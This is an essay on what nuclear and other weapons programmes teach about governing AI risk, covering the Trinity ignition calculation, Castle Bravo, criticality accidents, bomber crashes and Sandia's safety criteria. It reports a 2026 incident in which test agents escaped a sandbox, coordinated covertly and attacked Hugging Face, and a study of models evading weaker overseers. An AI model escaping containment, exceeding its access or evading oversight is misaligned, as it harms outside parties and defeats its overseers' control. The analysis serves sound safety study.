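# Weapons programmes as precedents for AI risk governance

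## How weapons programmes entered the debate on AI risk

A weapons programme is a state's organised effort to invent, build, test and deploy a weapon. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use these programmes as precedents. They describe how a military handled a dangerous technology and ask whether AI developers and governments should follow or avoid its example. Most of the comparisons concern nuclear weapons, but some concern missiles, submarines, aircraft, biological weapons or autonomous weapons.

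In US nuclear policy, "surety" means keeping weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for the defence outlet War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) applied the term to an accident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction) in a "sandbox", a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, found a weakness in the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task. Gibbons judged that the people at OpenAI had not done enough to ensure surety.

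She then applied the comparison to the whole industry. Armed forces keep nuclear weapons under guard in their own custody, while AI companies earn money by spreading their models quickly and widely. If advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, she reasoned, they deserve the same surety as warheads, and it is an open question whether anyone can provide it. She asked for stricter sandboxes in the near term, and said that public safety may also require delaying releases and strictly limiting AI systems that improve themselves. But in the same article she rejected another nuclear parallel, between a US president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company, who can decide alone to release a model. The president answers to voters, to Congress and to officers who may refuse an unlawful order, whereas the executive answers to investors.

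Comparing AI with weapons programmes has a practical purpose. Developers and governments must decide how to handle harms that AI has not yet caused on a large scale, and the people who ran weapons programmes faced similar decisions decades ago and left a record of what they tried. The comparison moved into politics soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, was a historical precedent for regulating technology (Röhrlich, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*). Leading AI scientists signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees, according to *Norocul se poate epuiza*,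 a Romanian news report by Digi24 on an essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

### Terms

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, or both beneficial and harmful ones. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that helps scientists make new drug compounds and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when it appeared in 2026. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, and a company that posts its weights for download cannot call the copies back.

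AI sensitivity is how far developers and governments should restrict AI knowledge, model weights or capabilities because of the harm their spread could do. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as sensitive when it at first shared the model only with a limited group, so that trusted users could fix weaknesses in their software before others found them.

Risk thresholds are easily confused with capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a level of risk, set in advance, above which nobody may use a system without further safeguards. For example, a rule might allow a plant to run only while its estimated chance of a major accident stays below one in a million per year. Military safety standards contain rules of this type. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which its developer has said it will add safeguards. A company might promise to tighten security around any model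 that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Risk depends not only on the model's abilities but also on who gets the model, how often they try to cause harm and whether the safeguards hold. Developers can roughly measure an ability by setting the model tasks. To use a risk threshold, they need to estimate the probability of harm, and they have very little data for estimating the probability of the worst harms from AI.

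### The life of a weapons programme

Weapons programmes differ by country and period, but most pass through research, development, testing and fielding, and different people check each step.

In research, scientists find out whether an effect is possible and how large it could be. The people who can check their calculations are mostly other scientists, along with the officials who pay for the work. Secrecy reduces their number, sometimes to a few colleagues in the same laboratory. In development, engineers at a contractor or a state laboratory turn the effect into a device. A government programme office reviews the design, and in a well-run programme safety engineers look for ways it could fail, ideally without reporting to the designers.

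The developer first tests whether the weapon meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary users then try it in realistic conditions. Armed forces often give this second job to a separate organisation, because the developer has reasons to want the weapon to pass. Fielding is the longest step. Units store, move, repair and perhaps use the weapon for decades, while commanders, inspectors, accident investigators and legislators oversee it. By then, ageing parts and careless habits may be greater hazards than the original design.

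The precedents that people cite in AI debates come from different stages of weapons programmes. The fear that a first nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere alight arose during research. Switches that stop a warhead from detonating in a fire are part of development, trials of autonomous weapons are part of testing, and the loss of an old aircraft in service is an example from fielding. These stages roughly correspond to research, model training, evaluation and release in AI, but a single AI company usually carries out all four, and its own staff do much of the checking.

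OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any release, so a rule covering only model releases would not have applied to the accident. Weapons builders put test ranges far from towns because they expect some tests to go wrong, and AI developers use sandboxes for the same reason.

### What the research on nuclear analogies covers

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that paired nuclear terms with "artificial intelligence", then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War rivalry.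 She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation, or proposed extending existing treaties to particular AI applications.

Those rules would probably exclude an author who thinks nuclear history teaches nothing about AI and says so briefly. The 43 works are therefore good evidence of how people use the analogy, but weaker evidence on whether they should. Hatz does cite and answer critics from outside the sample.

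She sorted the works into four problem areas:

- **The early years of a transformative technology.** These authors look mainly at the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control, and they disagree about whether secrecy helped.
- **International security and strategy.** Here the subjects are races, deterrence and limits on the spread of technology. Stafford and colleagues (2022), for example, combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race, and found that investment in safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages a competitor to deploy a less mature system sooner.
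- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is the favourite model, and also the one that draws the most criticism.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** This newer group borrows from nuclear power, aviation and medicines. One proposal would make developers demonstrate that certain risks stay below thresholds set beforehand, as nuclear regulators require of power plants.

Safety engineering inside weapons programmes hardly appears in this scheme. The domestic group deals with power stations, and the other three deal mostly with states and treaties. The closest exception is Ding (2024), who studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, and concluded that more complex technologies required more trust because each side risked exposing its secrets. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home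 is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. If they are right, the gap matters, because the checks inside a weapons programme may be more useful for domestic governance than treaties between states.

### How AI differs from nuclear technology

The works in Hatz's review repeatedly cite the same differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is software, while a bomb needs physical material that inspectors can track. AI is also a general-purpose technology, unlike nuclear weapons. It changes faster and is very hard for outsiders to monitor. Private companies lead its development, whereas states led the early nuclear work. Governments also lack a shared sense of danger about AI like the one that many authors trace to the bombing of Hiroshima.

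Klyman and Piliero describe these differences in more detail. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards by "fine-tuning" it, which means training it a little further on new data. Klyman and Piliero do acknowledge one helpful similarity between enriched uranium and advanced computer chips, which are both scarce physical inputs that few actors control.

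Historians dispute part of the list. Klyman and Piliero see a hard line between peaceful and military nuclear work, and nothing comparable in AI. Responding to arguments of this kind, Röhrlich argues that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line lay, and that governments settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. She also thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop proliferation. More than a decade passed between the end of the war and the founding of the IAEA in 1957, and several leading figures of the period thought the spread of nuclear weapons inevitable. If she is right, people who treat nuclear history as much tidier than AI today overstate two of the differences.

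Even the undisputed differences do not count equally against every precedent. Each one damages some methods and spares others.

| Difference | A method it undermines | A method that can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of an AI model cost almost nothing | Guarding and counting every item | Testing a model before its release |
| One model serves many purposes | Banning a whole class of device | Analysing the hazards of one particular use |
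| Private companies lead | Checks that rely on the state as owner | Checks that a regulator imposes on builders |
| Models change quickly | Approval procedures that take years | Stopping rules that developers fix in advance |
| No AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima has occurred | Treaties that depend on public alarm | Engineering practice inside a company |

### Whether an analogy needs similarity

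Hatz mainly argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly. She thinks nuclear history can supply concepts, provide warnings, and widen the range of options that people are willing to consider. She concedes that some similarity helps, but thinks these three uses require much less of it than copying a policy would. She is mostly right that the technologies need not resemble each other overall, but she is too lenient about differences in causes. The three uses also require different things of a precedent.

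The least demanding use of these precedents is to widen the range of options people consider. After 1945, senior officials seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body. This shows that an equally drastic idea for AI is not absurd, though it gives no reason to think the idea would succeed.

A concept borrowed from nuclear strategy brings an assumption with it. The columnist Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares two games from Cold War strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players would both gain by cooperating, but each has reason to betray the other. Over many rounds they can settle into a stable pattern, which is how Kluth sees nuclear deterrence. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Kluth thinks Chicken fits AI better because nothing about AI is stable yet. His choice of metaphor is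 in effect a prediction that could be wrong.

Warnings drawn from weapons programmes require the most from the comparison with AI. Ord (2022), one of the works in the review, observes that Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime US bomb programme, and infers that an AI developer should not postpone safety research in the hope of keeping a secret lead. This warning applies only if AI development shares the cause of the leak, which was that many people knew valuable ideas and a rival was determined to get them, however closely AI resembles the bomb in other respects.

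Hatz would answer that some warnings draw on differences between the old case and AI. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue that the institution will not transfer because inspectors can track uranium but cannot track software in the same way. This is a good argument, but it too requires someone to show first that nuclear inspection worked because inspectors tracked material. In both kinds of warning, the writer has to name a cause in the old case and then establish whether it operates in AI.

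It is hard to identify a cause from a single historical example. Scholars in the review acknowledge this problem with the negotiations over the control of atomic energy, which happened once and cannot be rerun with different participants. Engineering records are often better evidence of causes, because missiles, warheads and aircraft fail repeatedly and investigators can compare the failures.

Assessing a weapons precedent therefore means asking what made the method work or fail, whether the same condition holds for AI, and who cites the case and why.

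Surety is a convenient test of Gibbons' comparison. To the extent that it works for warheads, it does so because they are physical objects held by a single owner with armed guards. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers is in a somewhat similar position, because it can limit who has access to them and what the model can reach. It loses that control once it publishes the weights. If it sells access while keeping the weights, it retains custody but still has to worry about what customers do with the model. Gibbons' comparison is therefore strong for sandboxes and unreleased models, but weak for anything already available to download.

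Knowing who cites a case helps explain why people pick different parts of the same history, but it doesn't show whether the comparison is sound. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China cited the Manhattan Project to recommend a race for advanced AI. A former US nuclear war planner, writing in Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), wants two-person control over irreversible actions and rigorous tests before deployment, but also wants the United States to refuse any freeze while China advances. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites a Cold War missile treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology, but admits that such arrangements took decades to build and that there will not be that long for AI. A reply from the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the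 Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, takes up that admission and calls the history of arms control an inadequate model.

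## Nuclear experiments and tests whose effects were uncertain

On 16 July 1945 the United States exploded the first nuclear device in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier, physicists working on the bomb had asked whether such an explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety campaigner, treats their calculation as a model for AI companies. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he urged the companies to do a similar calculation before they release extremely powerful systems. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, used the story as a warning in 2026. In his telling, the Manhattan Project thought the test might ignite all the oxygen in the air and ran it anyway. Whether the episode is a model or a warning depends on what the physicists knew in 1945.

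### Why a bomb cannot ignite the air

At a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller proposed using the heat of a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, in a tank of heavy hydrogen. He also asked what the same heat would do to the nitrogen in the air. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

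Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, who worked through it in much more detail. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the result in 1946, a year after Trinity, in a report that stayed secret until 1979. Wiescher and Langanke explain the physics in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024).

A fire spreads if each burning patch heats the next one enough to burn too. A nuclear fire in air would have to do the same, so the heated air must gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. Call the rate of gain G and the rate of loss L. Both change with the temperature T. The three physicists called the ratio between them the "safety factor":

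S(T) = L(T) / G(T)

The fire can keep going only where S falls below 1.

The physicists first calculated how much energy fusion in the air could release. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei break up and rearrange more easily than oxygen nuclei, so nitrogen was the main concern. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires extremely hot air. In the most energetic outcome, two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV, a unit used for the energy of single particles). Nobody had measured how often such collisions lead to fusion, so wherever the physicists were uncertain, they assumed the more dangerous case. They credited each reaction with the full 17.7 MeV, although most would release less, and assumed that nuclei with enough energy to overcome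 the repulsion would fuse whenever they touched.

The loss comes from electrons, which separate from nuclei at these temperatures. The hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the free electrons, which emit it as X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the neighbouring nitrogen.

The loss was larger than the gain at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, which the three called a "disquieting feature" in a passage Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. The safety factor fell to about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV.

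A temperature of 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees, while a bomb heats the surrounding air to a few million. The physicists estimated that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to reach the dangerous range. The Trinity device held about 6 kilograms of plutonium, a lump that a person could hold in one hand (Carr, 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). Even with a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, the fire would stop, because X-rays leaving the very large ball of hot air would hit fast electrons, pick up energy from them and carry that away too.

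Konopinski and his colleagues allowed that the air might still burn in some more complicated way that they had not considered, and they asked for more work because their argument was complex and lacked experimental support. In the 1950s, a new accelerator at the Oak Ridge laboratory let Alexander Zucker measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, though for security reasons nobody told him directly why it mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that the nuclei fuse less readily than the 1946 calculation had assumed, so the error was on the safe side. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory found that igniting the oceans would require about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as seawater contains, plus a bomb of 20 million megatons.

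The physics was sound, but some of the evidence for it came after the test. In July 1945 the estimate of energy loss had some experimental support, from secret accelerator work at the University of Notre Dame, while the estimate of energy gain was theoretical. Bethe told Horgan that he felt completely certain at Trinity, and that his only worry was that a part he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. He was more careful in public just after the war. Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken", and Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". By 1976 he wrote that it was "simply impossible", and by 1991 he called the idea "absolute nonsense". Some of that change reflects better evidence, and some is probably hindsight.

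Zhao's version is therefore mostly wrong. The worry was about nitrogen, and the people who had done the calculation did not believe they were risking the planet. He would have a stronger case if he objected to who made the decision. A few scientists and officials assessed the risk in secret, and the public learned of it years later.

### Where "three in a million" came from

The famous figure of "approximately three in one million" dates from 1959, when Compton talked to the novelist Pearl Buck for the magazine The American Weekly. In her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been higher than that, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

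The physicist Adrian Kent looked for the source of that figure and could not find one. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the 1946 analysis contains no probability of catastrophe and no results from which anyone could derive one. It compares two rates and finds that one is always larger. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and added that it was far too large.

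Bethe had earlier said that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent doubts this, because Compton had strong reason to correct a published claim that he had been willing to risk humanity's future, and Kent knows of no attempt by him to do so. Compton had about three years to object, and was still giving lectures in the month before he died in 1962, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw the detailed calculations. Together, these points suggest that Compton did give the number, but as his own sense of an acceptable risk, many years after the event, and that it is not evidence of how dangerous the bomb was.

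Horgan's article and the Guardian's report on Tegmark both misquote the odds Compton described, three in a million, as "one in three million". Three in a million is about one in 333,000, so the misquotation makes the risk nine times smaller.

To see how much risk he was describing, multiply it by the number of people alive. The world's population in 1945 was about 2.3 billion:

2,300,000,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 6,900 expected deaths

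An expected number of deaths is an average over many imagined repetitions. In any real test, either nobody would have died this way or everybody would. Still, the average allows a comparison with other risks, and few people would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 6,900 bystanders. The calculation also leaves out everyone born later. AI Impacts, a research group, repeats it with a low estimate of 10 trillion future people and gets 30 million expected deaths.

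Kent used the same arithmetic against physicists of his own time. In 1999 some members of the public feared that a new particle collider at the Brookhaven laboratory might create a form of matter that would consume the earth. One group of physicists argued from the survival of stars that the chance of this over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called that safe. Kent replied that, with about 6 billion people alive, this limit meant only that the expected deaths were no more than 120. Another group at first said that a limit of roughly 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected. Kent did not dispute either group's theoretical arguments that the danger was not real. He objected that the physicists had called the risk small enough without first asking how small it needed to be.

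Kent based his own limit on the rules on public exposure to radiation. To be consistent with them, a risk of killing everyone would have to stay below about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year, even without counting future generations. He wanted people to agree on such a limit before any particular experiment was proposed, and experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. Compton's limit meets neither condition. It is also about three billion times looser than Kent's, though it covers a single wartime test and not a yearly risk. US weapon designers later had to meet written numerical limits, but only for accidental detonation. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any chance at all.

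### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. It was the first US test of a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could deliver. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons (equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT). The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the caption in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' reprint of an article by Bethe (1950).

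The fuel was a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Lithium comes in two forms, lithium-6 and the more common lithium-7. When neutrons from the first stage of the bomb hit lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers thought lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing, but they were wrong, according to an essay from the think tank FPRI (2015). Fast neutrons make lithium-7 produce tritium as well, as a contributor to the Physics Forums thread *How much risk with first nuclear explosion test?* explains, which meant that much of the lithium the designers had discounted acted as fuel.

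The explosion threw radioactive coral into the air, and the wind carried it east. Fallout came down on people on Rongelap and other atolls, who suffered burns and radiation sickness and had to leave their homes. It also reached American servicemen at a weather station and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

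Toby Ord compares Bravo with Trinity in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on risks to humanity's survival. American weapons physicists made two important predictions about fusion, and one of them was badly wrong. They were among the best in the world, and their mistake was an omission, which is hard to catch by checking the arithmetic.

For this reason a convincing argument does not reduce a risk to zero. The remaining risk comes mostly from the chance that the argument has a hole in it:

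chance of disaster ≈ chance the argument is flawed × chance of disaster if it is

If one in a thousand arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and a flaw brings a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the risk from flaws alone is 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit. These numbers are invented, and a physicist could reject them as far too high for atmospheric ignition, as Bethe surely would have. But the physicist would then have to defend a claim about how often good physicists make mistakes, which is much harder to test than a claim about nitrogen.

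One success and one failure do not show that the two calculations were equally unreliable, because they had different purposes. Konopinski and his colleagues wanted to know whether the worst case was possible, so they overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. The Bravo designers wanted to know the most likely yield. If they had used the earlier method, they would have calculated how large the explosion could get if all the lithium reacted, and set the danger zone to match. An omission can make a best estimate too high or too low, whereas pessimistic assumptions leave some margin for omissions.

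The Trinity team also prepared in case its fallout predictions were wrong. In May 1945 it blew up about 100 tons of TNT laced with radioactive material to see how the material would spread. Three weeks before Trinity, Oppenheimer wrote that even on the most extreme assumptions no community would receive a serious dose. The army nevertheless kept 144 soldiers ready with 140 vehicles, water and rations to evacuate nearby residents, Carr reports, and officials prepared a cover story about exploding gas shells to explain any evacuation.

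### The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin

In the same years, a much smaller kind of experiment at Los Alamos went wrong twice. If enough plutonium comes together, or if the material around it reflects enough neutrons back into it, a chain reaction starts and releases a burst of radiation. Physicists call this threshold criticality. To find exactly where it lay, they built up assemblies by hand and watched radiation counters as they approached it.

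Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin both knew the danger well. At Trinity they had monitored radiation while colleagues slid the plutonium core into the bomb, so that the assembly would not go critical with people nearby. In August 1945 Daghlian was working alone at night when he dropped a heavy metal brick onto a plutonium core. He died the next month, the first person to die in a criticality accident. In May 1946 Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver to hold two parts of the assembly apart, when the screwdriver slipped. He died on 30 May.

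The laboratory continued hand assembly after the first death and ended it after the second. From then on, operators ran these experiments by remote control from several hundred metres away. The physicists understood criticality, which the experiments were meant to measure, and their calculations had not failed, but their procedure left no room for a slip of the hand. Distance, unlike better physics, would have saved both men, because it protects people even from mistakes that nobody has thought of.

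### The Compton constant

Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate what he calls the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of an AI system much more capable than they are. He puts it at 90 per cent. He told the Guardian that companies have to come up with a percentage, and that saying they feel good about it is not enough. He thinks governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules if several companies published similar figures.

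It grew out of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark wrote with three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They studied a proposal for controlling very capable AI by having weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones. To measure how well this works, they set language models of different ability against each other in four games: a party game about spotting a liar, a debate in front of a judge, a search for sabotage in code, and a simulated conflict. One side played the overseer, and the other tried to get past it. The team then fitted curves showing how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability.

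The researchers measured ability with Elo scores, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1 game in 11. They then modelled a chain of supervision in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. When the strongest system was 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated that supervision would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in the debate game, but only 9 to 14 per cent of the time in the other three. A failure rate of around 90 per cent therefore depends on the 400-point gap and on the choice of game.

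Reading the figure as the chance of losing control of a real system requires several more assumptions. The system must be trying to escape supervision, and the curves must hold for systems far more capable than any the team tested. A failure in a game must also correspond to a failure in the world, with no other safeguard to catch it. Each of these assumptions could be true, but what Tegmark calls a constant also depends heavily on the gap the researchers chose. A smaller gap gives a much lower figure, and a larger gap gives a higher one.

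Konopinski and his colleagues had two advantages that AI researchers lack. They knew the laws that governed the process, and those laws limited how much energy a pair of nitrogen nuclei could release and how often nuclei of a given size could collide. They could therefore overstate the danger and still rule it out. Nobody knows a comparable limit on how well a future AI system could deceive its overseers. The 90 per cent figure is an estimate from a model, so it could be too high or too low, whereas a bound, in Kent's distinction, would establish that the risk is no higher than some value. Naming it after Compton is also unfortunate, since on the best evidence he never calculated anything of the kind.

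Other estimates of the danger from AI vary too widely to settle the matter. AI Impacts collected figures ranging from about 1 per cent, from two researchers who describe themselves as optimists, to near certainty. It found very few people willing to say how much risk they would accept. One of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, said he might accept as much as a 2 per cent chance of extinction if AI answered humanity's greatest questions. Counting only people alive today, a 2 per cent chance means about 160 million expected deaths, compared with 6,900 for Compton's limit.

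Tegmark's demand could still do some good if companies followed Kent's procedure. Tegmark would have each company calculate its own constant, so a company that prefers a low number could choose a small gap. Under Kent's procedure, outsiders would first agree on the assumptions and the acceptable limit, and people with no stake in the release would check the result. The figure might be no more accurate, but a company could not adjust it to suit a launch date.

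### When an AI test reaches outsiders

The accident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, looks much more like Bravo than like the fear before Trinity. In both accidents, the people in charge expected the effects to stay inside a boundary, and outsiders were harmed when they did not. Bravo did much more serious harm, because its fallout made people ill and drove them from their homes. A developer planning a test can still assume the worst about the sandbox, as Konopinski did about nitrogen, and work out what the agents could reach if it failed. If they could reach other companies' computers, the developer should add another barrier or not run the test.

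The Bravo team could not stop the fallout once the bomb had gone off, but an AI developer can shut down agents running on its own machines if someone notices a problem in time. A test of such agents therefore needs someone watching throughout who has the authority to stop it and, preferably, is not waiting for the results.

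## Preventing accidental nuclear detonation

The physicists at Trinity and Bikini worried about planned explosions, but once the United States kept thousands of warheads in bunkers, aircraft and missiles, its engineers also had to prevent accidental ones. They worked under a requirement called "always/never", which meant that a nuclear weapon must always work when ordered and never detonate otherwise. These two demands conflict. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that any part added to stop an accidental detonation can also fail during authorised use and leave the weapon a dud. Weaver works at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the electrical and safety systems of US warheads.

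In the early years, crews could prevent an accidental nuclear detonation by keeping the weapon in two pieces. The nuclear core, or pit, travelled in its own container, and someone inserted it shortly before use, usually in the bomb bay during flight. Without the core, an accident could set off only the ordinary high explosive. In the late 1950s designers moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, in which the core is permanently inside the explosive. These needed less nuclear material and less maintenance, and were ready for immediate use. They also made missile warheads possible, since nobody can insert a core while a missile is in flight (Wolfgang 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). But a bomber that crashed now carried complete bombs, and only switches and sensors kept electricity away from their detonators.

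### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up with two 4-megaton hydrogen bombs on board. Three of the eight crew members died. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has posted two Sandia reports that describe each bomb's descent.

As the aircraft tore apart, it pulled out the safety pins on the first bomb's arming rods. The bomb then went through the same steps as in a deliberate attack. Its parachute opened, its battery came on, and it landed almost undamaged. It did not explode because one switch, controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe". The second bomb's parachute failed to open, so its arming sequence went no further, and the bomb broke apart on impact. One piece containing uranium was never recovered, and the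 Air Force bought an easement to prevent unauthorised digging there.

Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the Goldsboro accident in 1969. He counted four safety mechanisms on the first bomb and found that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of them. Weaver quotes him describing the fourth as "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". A small motor turned switches of this type when it received 28 volts from the aircraft, so a loose wire or a short circuit could turn them too. Some of the other safety devices were sensors meant to activate under the conditions of a real drop, but Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, concluded from Goldsboro that a bomb falling by accident goes through almost the same conditions. The slides for Donnell's paper report that 25 of the cockpit-controlled switches moved by accident between 1961 and 1981,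 through faulty equipment or human error.

Two later crashes scattered plutonium. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and the high explosive in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants to the United States. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. Both aircraft were on airborne alert, under which armed bombers stayed in the air around the clock. The military permanently ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash.

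The United States had 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980 by official count, and none produced a nuclear explosion. The last was the explosion of a Titan II missile at Damascus, Arkansas.

### The Walske criteria

Officials had tried to quantify the danger since the 1950s. An early Pentagon study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as great natural disasters such as earthquakes. It recommended limiting the probability to 1 in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 per year for atomic bombs. By the 1960s, a typical specification allowed a one-in-a-million chance that a warhead would detonate prematurely during storage, transport and handling.

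One in a million of what? Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, describes how that question led to a new standard. Stevens ran nuclear safety at Sandia, and he recalls that the specification did not give a unit. It could have meant one in a million per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon to the civilian weapon builders, saw what would follow if it meant per weapon. Stevens illustrates the problem with a round figure of 10,000 weapons:

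10⁻⁶ per weapon × 10⁴ weapons = 10⁻², or 1 in 100

A 1 per cent chance of an accidental nuclear explosion was politically indefensible. Sandia's engineers told Walske that they had meant a one-in-a-million chance for each weapon in each accident. Walske therefore wrote separate limits for accidents and for normal conditions, and issued them on 14 March 1968. *Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017) reproduces the text for bombs, and Stevens reproduces the text for missile warheads.

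| Situation | Highest allowed probability of premature nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal environments, before the pre-arm signal (bombs) or launch (warheads) | 1 in 10⁹ per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environments, before the pre-arm signal or launch | 1 in 10⁶ per weapon exposure or accident |
| Bombs, after the pre-arm signal, if the detonation would endanger the aircraft | 1 in 10³ |
| Missile warheads, after launch and before the final arming signal | 1 in 10⁴ |

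A normal environment is one that planners expect, and the weapon must remain fully reliable in it. In an abnormal environment, such as a fire, a crash or a lightning strike, the weapon must remain safe but isn't expected to keep working. The limits on accidental detonation become much looser after the pre-arm signal, the first step in readying a bomb for use, because the crew now wants the weapon to work.

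Repeating the multiplication with the first limit gives 10⁻⁹ × 10⁴ = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000 over the life of a stockpile that size. Stevens thought this was probably acceptable. The second limit applies to accidents. If there were 32 more accidents, each involving one weapon that only just met the limit, the combined chance of a nuclear explosion would be about 1 in 31,000. Walske asked how small the risk had to be, as Kent wanted physicists to do, but he judged this by what a politician could defend in public.

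Walske also required every weapon to be "one-point safe". A nuclear weapon works only if its high explosive detonates at several points at once and squeezes the core evenly. In a crash or fire, the explosive is likely to go off at a single point, and the chance of this causing a nuclear explosion must be below one in a million. Under Wolfgang's version of the criteria, any nuclear yield above the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT is a failure.

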